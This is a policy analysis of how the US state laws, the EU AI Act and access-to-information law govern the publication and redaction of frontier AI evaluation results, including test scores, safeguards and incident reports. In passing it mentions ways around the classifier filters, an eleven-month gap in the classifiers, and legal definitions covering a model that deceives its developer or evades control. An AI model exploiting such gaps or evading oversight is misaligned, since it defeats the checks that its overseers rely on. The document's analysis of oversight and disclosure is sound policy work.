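# Designing disclosure rules for AI evaluations that survive security and trade-secret exemptions

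## What AI evaluations contain and how secrecy exemptions work

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models, built by companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Before releasing one, the developer runs evaluations, which are structured tests of what the model can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards work. Some of these tests cover grave dangers, such as whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer systems. Legislators in several places now require developers to publish part of the results, and citizens can ask public bodies for some of the rest. Disclosure laws nearly always contain exemptions, or legal grounds for withholding information, and those for security and business secrets affect AI most. How much the public learns depends on what the documents contain, who holds them and how legislators drafted the exemptions.

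### The parts of an evaluation report

Developers publish most of their results in a system card, a document released with the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards, runs to more than 200 pages. Anthropic also writes risk reports every few months, which are wider in scope. The February *Risk Report* (2026) covers the company's security controls and all its models, including those it runs only internally.

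Evaluations usually start with a threat model, an account of who might do harm and how an AI model would help them. Each threat model comes with a threshold, and Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches the higher one if it could replace the few specialists a team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having passed only the lower threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra met the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools the model can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

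The evaluations also include scores. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, and Anthropic counts anything above 0.80 as notable. On a virology test that includes images, it scored 0.58, against an average of 0.221 for human experts. Another test measured whether the model could design DNA fragments that evade screening by gene-synthesis companies. It met every criterion for one of ten pathogens, while Anthropic's "low concern" level requires meeting them for all ten. Human experts also rated the model's help on a scale from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists rated it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it 0.

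Anthropic used judgment to decide whether the model had crossed a threshold, because none of these numbers settles the question, and it admitted some uncertainty about its decision. A reader who wants to check that decision therefore needs the reasoning and the test conditions as well as the scores. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out a reporting standard with 28 criteria for chemical and biological tests. The criteria cover, among other things, the number of questions, the exact model version, the safeguards active during testing, the number of runs, the margin of error and any notable disagreement over what the results mean. Safeguards matter because a model that refuses to answer gets a low score regardless of its capabilities. For this reason, Anthropic took several of its biology scores from a version without the training that makes the model refuse.

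Each score comes from a set of test questions, few of which developers publish. McCaslin and colleagues ask for at least one example per test, with the dangerous parts redacted where necessary. Their example is a request for a protocol to enhance a pathogen, with the pathogen, trait, genes and laboratory steps redacted. A reader can still see the type of task, the kind of laboratory it assumes and its difficulty, which is at the 54th percentile for the test.

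System cards also cover safeguards. Anthropic described a two-stage filter for cyberattacks, in which a probe reads the model's internal activity and passes suspicious traffic to a second model that decides whether to block it. The company judged the filter extremely difficult, but possible, to bypass. OpenAI reported that Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks that hide malicious instructions in material the model reads, up from 96.23% for its predecessor.

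Last, a report should tell readers who did the testing and with what access. Anthropic ran most of its tests in-house. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had ten business days with Mythos 5.1 and could read the model's reasoning. It also received scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. METR drew on one source that it could not disclose, and it stated that it had not set out to verify compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts outside evaluators' access into three levels, from putting questions to the model with minimal background information up to full access to its internals and comprehensive information about it. The paper also notes that two outside evaluators of an earlier Claude model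 had less than a week.

### What could help an attacker or a competitor

Some of this material is dangerous to publish. McCaslin and colleagues list detailed information on acquiring chemical or biological weapons, on carrying out critical steps of an attack, and on little-known facts about particular pathogens. Full test questions and high-scoring answers can contain all of these. Charnock and colleagues add the weak points of classifiers (the filters that screen requests and answers) and methods for getting around them. The danger of publishing this second group depends on timing. According to a blog post, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had not previously noticed. Disclosing a gap while it is open invites attacks, but once the company has closed it, the same facts mostly help outsiders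 judge how well the company monitors its own safeguards.

Competitors would want different information, such as the training data, model architecture and other design and training choices that Charnock and colleagues point to. Anthropic omitted from its public risk report many of its leading indicators of how fast AI is speeding up its own research, calling them sensitive. A rival could plausibly learn something from them.

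Much of this protection rests on trade secret law. Under the EU's 2016 trade secrets directive and US federal law, information qualifies as a trade secret if outsiders do not generally know it, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A training method easily meets this test, but a bad safety score fits it poorly because a rival could not build anything with it. Disclosing the score might still drive customers away, and several of the exemptions below protect commercial interests or confidential business information generally, which is a much broader category than trade secrets.

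A large part of an evaluation gives little to attackers or competitors: the threat model, the threshold, the overall score and its margin of error, the number of questions, the model version, who the testers were, how much time and access they had, and the reasoning that led from the results to the release decision. Anthropic and OpenAI already publish much of this for their most sensitive tests. The best argument against calling it harmless is what McCaslin and colleagues call an attention hazard: a malicious person may learn from a high score on a weapons task that the model is worth trying. But a developer who announces that a model has crossed a danger threshold has already revealed that, and publishing the number of questions in the test adds almost nothing.

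Developers draw a similar line when they edit their own reports. In its *2025 Pilot Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic said it redacted text that would directly increase the risk of misuse, or that would reveal commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit to justify it. METR saw the full text and could comment on the cuts. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes another developer's promise to publish results while guarding against the same two harms. In each of the following cases, the developer decided what to cut, and the cuts varied in size. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) mentions five redacted passages, the contents page of Anthropic's February report lists an appendix whose title is missing, and The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an incident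 that the company redacted in its August report.

### Two routes to the public

An access-to-information law, such as the US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), lets anyone ask a public body for documents. Under FOIA, whose text is in GovInfo's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees*, the agency has 20 working days to decide whether to comply. Under a publication duty, the law specifies what someone must publish and when, without anyone having to request it. California and New York have put such duties on frontier developers.

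People can request only documents that a public body holds. FOIA applies to "agencies", meaning federal departments, government corporations, independent regulators and other parts of the executive branch, so it does not cover private AI companies. The EU's access law applies to documents that an institution holds, defined in a passage the Court of Justice quoted in *Kingdom of Sweden v. Commission of the European Communities and Others* as those "drawn up or received by it and in its possession". If a developer sends its full evaluation report to a regulator, people can request the report, subject to the exemptions. If the developer keeps the report to itself, the regulator can truthfully answer that it has no such document, and nobody needs to invoke an exemption. The same distinction applies to outside testers. British access law covers the files of the UK AI Security Institute because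 it is part of a government department, but FOIA does not cover the files of METR, a private nonprofit.

A publication duty on the developer closes that gap, but it covers only what legislators thought to list. Records requests can turn up information they did not foresee. In August 2026 the advocacy group Protect Democracy filed its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026), asking for the text of a voluntary White House framework for reviewing AI models before release. Officials had declined to disclose the framework's contents or the companies taking part, and a duty on developers to publish test results would not have made the framework public.

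### How an exemption is built

To withhold a document under a class exemption, a public body only has to show that it belongs to a category named in the statute, while under a harm test the body must show that release would cause a stated harm. In EU law, according to an *Access Info Europe Case Note*, the institution has to explain how the risk to the protected interest is both real and reasonably foreseeable. The difference is large for evaluation reports, because a class exemption for "information from a security agency" covers even a harmless table of scores, whereas a harm test would require the agency to explain what an attacker could do with the table.

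Harm tests can end up exempting whole classes of documents. EU courts let institutions rely on a general presumption for some kinds of document, which allows them to refuse access to every document of that kind without examining each one. But the European Central Bank cannot use the presumption for its supervisory work and has to justify each refusal from the content of the documents, according to the European Ombudsman's guide to the access rules.

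Under a public-interest override, the body must release even exempt information if the public interest in disclosure outweighs the interest the exemption protects. The EU regulation has an override for commercial interests but none for public security. A 2010 commentary on maurizioturco.it objects that some security documents may be essential to public debate, and that it is hard to see why no public interest could ever outweigh the exemption. The objection has force for AI, because the danger that makes a finding about a model a security matter also makes it a matter of public interest. Even where an override exists, it may have little effect, to judge from the title of Wyatt's *The Anaemic Existence of the Overriding Public Interest in Disclosure*, a study of how the EU's courts have interpreted the override.

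Severance means releasing the parts of a document that are not exempt and blacking out the rest. FOIA requires agencies to do this and to mark how much they deleted and under which exemption, unless the marking itself would do harm. In *Schiller v. NLRB*, a 1992 case described in the Department of Justice's *FOIA Update*, an agency had withheld five documents entirely. The appeals court read them in private, doubted that the exemptions covered every passage, and sent the case back to determine what the agency could release. The EU regulation also provides for partial release, and the British Act has much the same effect because it gives a right to information rather than to whole documents. The blacked-out test question from McCaslin and colleagues suggests that even the most sensitive page of an evaluation report can be partly released.

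The table sets out the main exemptions in three laws: FOIA, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 1049/2001* (2001) and the UK Freedom of Information Act 2000.

| Provision | What it protects | Class or harm test | Public-interest override |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Exemption 1 | Properly classified defence and foreign-policy secrets | Class, plus foreseeable harm | No |
| US Exemption 3 | Information that another statute keeps secret | Set by the other statute | No |
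| US Exemption 4 | Trade secrets; confidential commercial or financial information from outside government | Class, plus foreseeable harm | No |
| EU Article 4(1)(a) | Public security, defence, international relations, economic policy | Harm | No |
| EU Article 4(2) | Commercial interests, including intellectual property | Harm | Yes |
| UK section 23 | Information from or about the security services | Class | No |
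| UK section 24 | National security | Secrecy must be necessary | Yes |
| UK section 41 | Information from others whose release would be an actionable breach of confidence | Class | Not in the Act, but confidence law has a public-interest defence |
| UK section 43 | Trade secrets; commercial interests | Class for trade secrets, harm for the rest | Yes |

"Foreseeable harm" refers to a general FOIA rule that an agency may withhold information only if it reasonably foresees harm to an interest that the exemption protects, or if the law forbids disclosure. If a statute bans release, the agency does not need to show harm. Exemption 3 covers information that such statutes protect. Any federal law passed since the OPEN FOIA Act of 2009 must cite the exemption by paragraph to qualify, so Congress could shield evaluation results this way only deliberately.

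In Britain, section 23 could cover a good deal of AI testing. If GCHQ, the signals-intelligence agency, contributed to an evaluation, its contribution would be exempt, however harmless. Where the British override applies, a body may withhold information only if the case for secrecy outweighs the case for release, so it must release the information if the two are equal.

### Who reviews a refusal

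A requester who meets a refusal can turn to a court, an information commissioner or an ombudsman, depending on the country.

In the United States, a federal judge reviews the agency's refusal afresh, may read the records in private, and can order the agency to produce them. The agency bears the burden of justifying its refusal, and the judge can punish officials for contempt if they disobey the order. Requesters often ask for a Vaughn index, a list describing each withheld record and the exemption claimed, because it is hard to challenge the withholding of a document they have never seen. EU judges can also examine the documents, but their usual remedy is to annul the refusal, after which the institution has to decide again. They defer to institutions on security. A ruling in Statewatch's *EU case law summary access regulation* allows the Council, which represents the member governments,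 "a wide discretion" over whether disclosure could undermine the public interest.

An information commissioner is an independent official who decides disputes over access to information, and in many countries those decisions are binding. The British commissioner can demand to see the withheld information and order its release, and either side can appeal to a tribunal. In national security cases, however, a minister can sign a certificate that counts as conclusive proof that the exemption applies, unless the tribunal quashes it. Neither the US federal government nor the EU has a commissioner with power to order release under its general access law.

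An ombudsman investigates complaints against public bodies but can usually only make recommendations. The European Ombudsman can inspect the disputed documents and find that an institution handled a request badly, but the institution can still refuse to release them. The nearest American equivalent, the Office of Government Information Services, offers mediation and may issue advisory opinions. Complaining costs far less than a lawsuit, which matters when a journalist or small charity is seeking documents from a ministry.

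## What the frontier AI laws let developers and governments withhold

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws requiring frontier developers to publish safety information, and the EU regulates the same companies through its AI Act. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, the three state laws have nearly identical definitions, requirements and enforcement. OpenAI has endorsed them as the basis for a de facto national standard, an approach it calls "reverse federalism". New York and Illinois copied much of their text, including the clause on redactions, word for word from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53.

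California's law is already in force. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and, on 27 March 2026, signed an amendment that replaced its text. The new version takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The law's main publication duties for large developers start in 2028.

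### What the state laws require developers to publish

All three laws apply to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and they place the heaviest duties on "large frontier developers", which have annual revenue above $500 million. A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it defines dangerous capabilities, tests for them, decides whether to release a model and responds to incidents. When it releases a model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarizes its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card that contains the required information counts as a transparency report. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon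 of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control.

Developers have a lot of room in deciding what to put in their "summaries". None of the three laws requires them to include the number of test questions, the margin of error, the safeguards active during testing or most of the other details a reader needs to check a result. Illinois calls for a machine-readable format to help people verify claims about models, but it doesn't require any additional content. A developer doesn't have to explain leaving a bad score out of a summary, because the omission is not a redaction. The main protection is a ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

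The duty to publish a transparency report also depends on whether a developer "deploys" a model, which means making it available to a third party. Giving it to an outside evaluator for testing does not count. A company could therefore use its most capable model internally for months without publishing any evaluation of it. The laws cover this period through summaries that developers send to the state in confidence.

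### Who decides on redactions, and who can object

These laws let the developer decide what to redact. SB 53 permits redactions "necessary to protect" the developer's trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with any federal or state law. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which became the March amendment, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) list the same grounds.

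As written, the list is fairly narrow. It protects trade secrets but not commercial interests in general, so a developer has little ground for removing a poor safety score. The word "necessary" also implies something like severance, meaning that if removing one sentence protects the secret, the developer has no ground for removing the whole page.

The permission to redact material to comply with other laws could be the broadest of these grounds. If federal law barred a developer from revealing a test result, for example because an agency had classified it, the developer could redact it without showing that release would cause harm. California's SB 53 goes further and does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with the terms of a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. A confidentiality clause in a federal testing agreement might then override a duty to publish. The New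 York amendment has no such exception.

A developer that redacts a document must describe the "character and justification" of the cut in the published version. This resembles a Vaughn index, except that no judge reads it. A useful entry might explain that the company removed two paragraphs on how a filter recognises requests about pathogens, because they would help people get around it. But the duty applies only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction". A developer could write "removed for public safety" and claim that any further detail would be dangerous. Some exception of this kind is reasonable, because a precise description of a secret can give it away. The drafters could still have required a minimum, such as the length of the passage and the ground for removing it.

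The developer must keep the unredacted information for five years. California and New York do not require it to send this information to any official, though an attorney general could presumably demand it in an investigation. In Illinois an outside auditor, whom the developer pays, must have access to the unredacted documents, but the state receives only a redacted copy of the auditor's report. If officials ask the developer for access to the report, the developer may still make the redactions that the act allows in published documents.

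Members of the public cannot challenge a redaction under any of these acts. Access-to-information laws do not cover the developer's own files, and only the state attorney general can sue for a penalty. New York and Illinois expressly rule out private lawsuits. The attorney general could argue that a document with unnecessary redactions is not the "compliant document" that the law requires, but would have to show that a redaction was unnecessary, which is hard without reading the redacted text. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation in California, while in New York and Illinois it rises to $3 million after the first violation. None of the three laws has a public-interest override for redactions, so a redaction that meets the legal test stands however much the public needs the information.

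### Incident reports and internal use

The definition of a critical safety incident already limits what developers must report. Theft of a model's weights, the numbers produced by training that make up the model, is reportable only if it results in death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer counts if it subverts the developer's controls and materially increases catastrophic risk, but not if it happens in a test designed to elicit it. Officials receive reports of anything outside the definition only if the developer or a member of the public volunteers them.

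California gives developers 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. New York and Illinois give them 72 hours from when they have enough facts to reasonably believe an incident has occurred. Reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services in New York, and to the emergency management agency and the attorney general in Illinois. In all three states, a developer that finds an imminent risk of death or serious injury must also alert a suitable authority within 24 hours.

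The public cannot get these reports by request. Each law exempts them from the state's access-to-information law as a class, with no harm test, override or expiry date. The exemptions also cover the summaries of risk from internal use, which large developers normally send every three months. The states required a redacted public version of frameworks but not of these summaries. Illinois also exempts the unredacted audit report and the auditor's working papers if the state obtains them.

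California's constitution requires legislators to justify, in findings, any statute that limits public access to official records. The legislators found that the reports might include details that would endanger the public or hamper the response to an incident if released. They did not cite trade secrets. Their finding is a sound reason to withhold some reports for some time, since a report filed within days might describe a weakness that the developer has not yet fixed. But it does not justify withholding a whole report when only part of it is dangerous, and the concern about hampering the response no longer applies once the response is over.

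A better argument for the class exemption is that secrecy makes developers more candid. A company that expects its report to become public has a motive to write as little as possible, or to decide that an event falls outside the definition. The argument is weaker where the law penalizes failure to report, as it does here for large developers. Still, the developer usually decides alone whether an event qualifies.

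The public may get statistics instead of the reports. Each state must produce an annual report with "anonymized and aggregated" information about incidents, starting in January 2027 in California, January 2028 in New York and January 2029 in Illinois. Officials must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must send the report to the governor and legislators, but the laws do not expressly require them to post it online. Because only a handful of companies build frontier models, officials may find it hard to describe a serious incident in any detail without revealing which company was involved, and a report covering one or two incidents could contain little more than a count.

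New York's new office has more freedom than its Californian counterpart. Its annual report may include any information the office considers relevant to the safety of frontier models. The office may also consider additional publication requirements, and the statute's example is information after a critical safety incident. The office could try to use this power, without an amendment to the act, to make developers publish an account of an incident once they have dealt with it. A developer might dispute how far a power to "consider" requirements extends.

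The New York exemption also appears to contain a drafting mistake. It covers reports on internal use made under section 1421, but the duty to send them is in section 1422. A requester could argue that the reports are therefore not exempt, although a court may well treat the wrong section number as a slip. Similarly, Illinois exempts employee reports made under section 30 of its act, but the provisions on those reports are in section 20.

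All three states may let a developer meet its incident-reporting duty by following a designated federal rule. New York requires developers who do so to send the state a copy of each report. California does not, so incidents reported only to the federal government might be missing from California's annual statistics. Illinois will accept a federal rule only if the rule also requires independent audits.

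### What legislators removed, and why

An early draft of California State Senator Scott Wiener's bill would have required large developers to publish a protocol describing their testing procedures "in specific detail" (CalMatters, *SB 53*, 2025). The final act instead requires a framework describing how the developer "approaches" testing. Legislators also deleted a requirement that developers hire independent auditors from 2030. Even under that draft, the public would not have seen the audit summaries, which were exempt from the state's public records act. Under late amendments, developers submit their assessments of internal-use risk to the Office of Emergency Services through a confidential channel, and those assessments are exempt from public records requests.

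New York's changes were larger, and they did not all favour secrecy. The legislature passed the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) in June of that year. This version would have required developers to publish their safety protocols with "appropriate redactions" to protect trade secrets, public safety, privacy and information controlled by other laws. The attorney general and the state's homeland security division could have requested access to the protocols with redactions "only to the extent required by federal law". Developers could therefore have withheld text from the public, but not from the state, on trade-secret grounds. The amended act does not include this right of access.

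The original also required developers to keep records of their tests and results, detailed enough for a third party to repeat the testing procedure. Its broader definition of an incident included the theft of model weights where this clearly increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had yet been hurt. It had no special exemption for incident reports, so a requester would have faced only the exemptions in New York's general access law. Penalties ran up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

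In other respects the amended New York act is better for the public. The 2025 version required developers to record test results but not to publish them or explain redactions. The amendment requires them to publish summaries of the results at each release and to describe and justify any redactions. It also kept some of the detail that California gave up, by requiring frameworks to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject. However, the amendment took away state officials' right to read the whole protocol.

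New York's sponsors presented the bill as a safeguard against severe dangers. In *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, the State Senate cited AI help with biological weapons, automated crime, and a growing view among experts that the time to act might be short. In the amendment, the legislature argued more directly for compulsory disclosure. It found that major developers had already published frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them provided enough information or did so consistently. SB 53 has nearly the same finding.

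Opponents objected to the state's power as well as to the burden on companies. The Reason Foundation's *New York's RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* criticised the bill for giving authority to the attorney general and executive agencies at the legislature's expense. In *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, Andrews reports that the final text reduced developers' obligations after pressure from the technology industry, although the sponsors wanted stronger rules. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the result as closer alignment with California. Companies that operate in both states would benefit from a single set of rules, but this does not explain why New York had to align on the weaker provision for state access.

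In Illinois, Anthropic, Senate Republicans, the group Secure AI and the state's emergency management agency all raised concerns about the bill. Legislators responded with amendments on auditors' qualifications, the content of audits and the protection of proprietary information, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. They also delayed the law from 2027 to 2028 and made clear that private citizens could not sue. The enacted law lets a developer make auditors work on its premises and restrict their note-taking and copying. These restrictions are sensible protections against leaks, but they don't justify redacting the state's copy of the audit report, since the act already exempts an unredacted copy from public requests.

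### The European rules

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, a category that includes frontier models, to disclose different information to different audiences. *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (Margoni and King, 2026) describes how authorities can obtain technical documentation, companies that build on a model receive what they need to use it, and the public gets a summary of the training content. Sensitive information goes to narrower audiences under confidentiality. Evaluation results are part of the technical documentation, so the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, has a right to see them, but developers don't have to publish them. Developers of the most capable models must also report serious incidents to the AI Office, but they don't have to tell the public.

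Developers can sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to demonstrate that they comply with the EU AI Act. Signatories promise to give the AI Office their safety framework and a report on each model, without redactions unless national security law requires them. They also promise to publish summaries of both, with a high-level description of the risk assessment results and the safeguards. The AI Office therefore sees much more than officials in California or New York.

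The promise to the public is weaker, since signatories must publish only if and to the extent that publication is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks. They need not publish anything for a model that qualifies as at least as safe as one already assessed. They may remove material that would undermine their safeguards, as well as "sensitive commercial information", whether or not it is a trade secret. The code does not require them to describe what they removed or why.

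Once documents reach the authorities, Article 78 of the act (reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 78*) requires the Commission, national authorities and everyone else involved in applying the act to respect the confidentiality of what they obtain. The protected interests include intellectual property, confidential business information, trade secrets, public and national security, and the authorities' own inspections and audits. The European Commission's *Recital 167*, part of the act's official explanation, gives the aim as "trustful and constructive cooperation" among authorities. However, Oxford Law Blogs (2025) warns that companies may claim basic facts about how a system works as proprietary and so obstruct the act's transparency duties.

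Article 78 is less absolute than the American exemptions for incident reports because it protects particular interests rather than exempting whole classes of documents. Its trade-secret protection also has exceptions, listed in Article 5 of the EU's trade secrets directive, which include journalism and revealing wrongdoing in the public interest. Authorities may still issue warnings. Because the AI Office belongs to the Commission, anyone can request its documents under Regulation 1049/2001. Article 78 does not mention that regulation, so the EU's courts may have to decide how the two interact, and in particular whether the Commission can apply a general presumption of secrecy to developers' reports.

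Article 78 also allows authorities to request only data that is strictly necessary for their work, and requires them to delete it as soon as they no longer need it for the purpose for which they obtained it. This limits the damage from a leak or a hack, but the Commission may no longer have an evaluation report when a researcher asks for it several years later.

The strictest rules on secrecy claims in any of these laws are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect in August. They apply when the Commission opens proceedings that could end in a fine for the developer of a general-purpose model. The Commission can then set a deadline for a company to:

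- substantiate its claim for each document or part of a document
- supply a version with the secrets clearly redacted
- describe each piece of redacted information in terms that are not confidential

If the company does not comply, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. It may also disclose secret information if there is "an overriding interest in its disclosure". It must give the company a week to object, and if the company objects, the Commission can issue a reasoned decision setting a date for disclosure.

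This procedure supplies most of what the state laws lack. An official can test a company's secrecy claim, a company's failure to respond counts against it, and a sufficiently important interest can override even a valid claim. But the Commission wrote the procedure mainly to protect a company's right to see the evidence against it, and the main recipients of the disclosed material are that company and its outside lawyers and experts. The rules give the public no right to the redacted versions and do not cover the reports that developers send during routine supervision. To use the procedure for public disclosure, a legislator would have to extend it to those reports and require the Commission to publish the redacted versions.

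In July, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act but left Article 78 unchanged. It requires the AI Office to publish its decisions on non-compliance and on binding commitments, including the names of the parties, the main content and any penalties, while respecting confidential information. This duty covers decisions about certain AI systems, such as a chatbot that a developer builds on its own model, but not about the underlying models. It could make some evaluation findings public, but only after the AI Office has decided a case.

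### The provisions compared

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What developers must publish | Framework; summaries of risk assessments and results at release | Same, with the framework "in detail" | Same as California, with machine-readable summaries and a redacted audit report | Act: summary of training content. Code: summarised framework and model report, where necessary for systemic risk |
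| Who decides on redactions | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer for what it publishes; Commission for documents it holds |
| Grounds | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | Same | Same | Code: safeguards and sensitive commercial information. Article 78: business secrets, security, investigations |
| Reasons | Character and justification, as far as secrecy allows | Same | Same | None required by the code; Commission can demand them in proceedings that may lead to a fine |
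| Who sees the full version | Developer, which keeps it for five years | Same | Developer and auditor | AI Office, if the developer signed the code |
| Who can challenge secrecy | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general | Commission, in those proceedings; anyone, for documents the Commission holds |
| Incident reports | To the state in 15 days; exempt from requests; annual statistics from 2027 | 72 hours; exempt; statistics from 2028 | 72 hours; exempt; statistics from 2029 | To the AI Office; Article 78 applies |

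The statutes alone do not show how much developers and governments will withhold under these clauses. A developer with broad permission to redact may publish nearly everything because customers and researchers expect it, and a strict necessity test has little effect if no attorney general checks the redactions. It is also unclear how much the special exemptions for incident reports add, since officials might have withheld many of the same pages under their general access laws. Whether they could have done so depends on how willing courts are to question an official's claim that disclosure would be dangerous.

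## Court cases on security exemptions

In *EPA v. Mink* (1973), the US Supreme Court ruled that judges could not review whether a document stamped "secret" was properly classified. Congress responded in 1974 by amending FOIA over President Ford's veto. Exemption 1 now covers only records that are "in fact properly classified", and judges may read them in private to check. Judges use this power sparingly in security cases, though, and an agency that prepares its paperwork well can often keep a document secret without any judge having read it.

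### How a refusal survives in an American court

An official first has to classify the information. Executive Order 13526, issued in 2009, allows this only if the government owns, produced or controls the information, it falls within a subject the order lists, and the official can describe the damage that release would cause. The subjects include the vulnerabilities and capabilities of systems that bear on national security, which could cover most results from a government test of a frontier model. Officials may not classify information to conceal a violation of law or to avoid embarrassment. They may classify a document after someone has requested it, but only if a senior official directs the decision on that document.

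If the requester sues, the agency files a sworn statement and, usually, a Vaughn index. The index is named after *Vaughn v. Rosen* (1973), in which a law professor sought reports on how agencies managed their staff. The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court behind many of the leading FOIA rulings, rejected a blanket claim covering the whole set and required an itemised list. The D.C. Circuit (2025) restated the test for a sworn statement. It must justify the secrecy in reasonably specific detail and show that the information logically falls within the exemption, and there must be no contrary evidence or sign of bad faith. An agency that meets this test wins without a trial. Requesters seldom have contrary evidence because they have never seen the record.

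The court took that test from *Larson v. Department of State* (2009), a leading example of deference. People affected by political violence in Guatemala had asked for intelligence records, and the CIA and the National Security Agency refused. The D.C. Circuit gave "substantial weight" to the agencies' predictions of harm, since judges know little about intelligence work, and held that the trial judge had not needed to read the records. Deference is sensible when a judge can't easily tell, for example, whether one line in a cable would identify an informant. But checking whether a record matches the official's description takes no knowledge of intelligence, and the judge is the only person outside the agency who can do it.

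Agencies can justify withholding even harmless-looking details by arguing that an adversary would piece them together, an argument known as the mosaic theory. In *Halperin v. CIA* (1980), the requester wanted the names of lawyers the CIA had hired and the fees it paid them. The D.C. Circuit compared such facts to pieces of a jigsaw puzzle and let the agency withhold both. In AI evaluations, an attacker would learn little from one score on a hacking test, but might learn which safeguard to attack from scores for ten versions of a model, with and without each safeguard. The same argument could be made about almost any fact. A judge could limit it by requiring the agency to explain what the other pieces are and what they would reveal together, but courts have often accepted less.

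Exemption 3 lets an agency withhold information that another statute bars it from releasing. The judge decides only whether that statute qualifies and whether it covers the information. In *CIA v. Sims* (1985), the requesters sought the names of people and institutions that had worked on MKULTRA, the CIA's mind-control research programme. A 1947 statute made the agency's director responsible for protecting "intelligence sources and methods". The Supreme Court held that the statute qualified, and that academic researchers could count as intelligence sources.

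Requesters sometimes win security cases, often because officials have already disclosed too much in public. In *New York Times v. Department of Justice* (2014), the newspaper and the American Civil Liberties Union sought the legal memorandum justifying the drone killing of Anwar al-Awlaki, an American citizen, in Yemen. The trial judge ruled for the government, but a federal appeals court in New York reversed because officials had publicly defended the legality of such strikes and the government had released a paper containing much of the same analysis. The court ordered the government to release the memorandum with the sensitive passages removed.

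Agencies also lose when they pick the wrong exemption. In *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011), a resident of Washington State asked for maps and data on explosives stored at a local naval base. The Navy had not classified them and withheld them under Exemption 2, which concerns internal personnel rules. The Supreme Court ruled against the Navy but noted that the government could classify such material or ask Congress for help. By the end of the year, Congress had passed a statute that lets the Defense Department withhold security information about its critical infrastructure if the department first decides in writing that the public interest in disclosure does not outweigh the need for secrecy. Such public-interest tests are rare in American security law, and legislators could copy this one for AI.

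### How European and British courts review security refusals

EU judges review security refusals lightly, and Article 4(1)(a) does not let them weigh the public interest in disclosure against secrecy. José Maria Sison, a Filipino exile on the EU's terrorist list, asked the Council for the documents behind its decision to list him. In *Sison v Council* (2007), the Court of Justice held that judges should check only whether the Council had followed procedure, given reasons, stated the facts accurately and avoided a manifest error or a misuse of its powers. Sison's need for the documents made no difference. The Council could also keep secret which countries had supplied them.

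The mosaic argument has also succeeded in Europe. Two activists, Luisa Izuzquiza and Arne Semsrott, asked Frontex, the EU's border agency, for the names of ships it had used in the Mediterranean in the summer of 2017. Frontex replied that smugglers could combine the names with public ship-tracking data to work out where it patrolled. In 2019 the General Court agreed, even though that summer's operation was over.

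Even under light review, an institution must explain how disclosure would cause harm. Sophie in 't Veld, a member of the European Parliament, asked for a legal opinion on a planned agreement to give the United States data on bank transfers. The Council refused, arguing that release would harm international relations, an interest that Article 4(1)(a) protects alongside security. In *Council v In 't Veld* (2014), the Court of Justice upheld a ruling that partly annulled the refusal. The Council could keep its negotiating aims secret, but it had not shown specifically how revealing a disagreement about the legal basis would harm international relations. A similar argument might help someone who asks the AI Office for the reasoning behind an evaluation decision rather than the test material.

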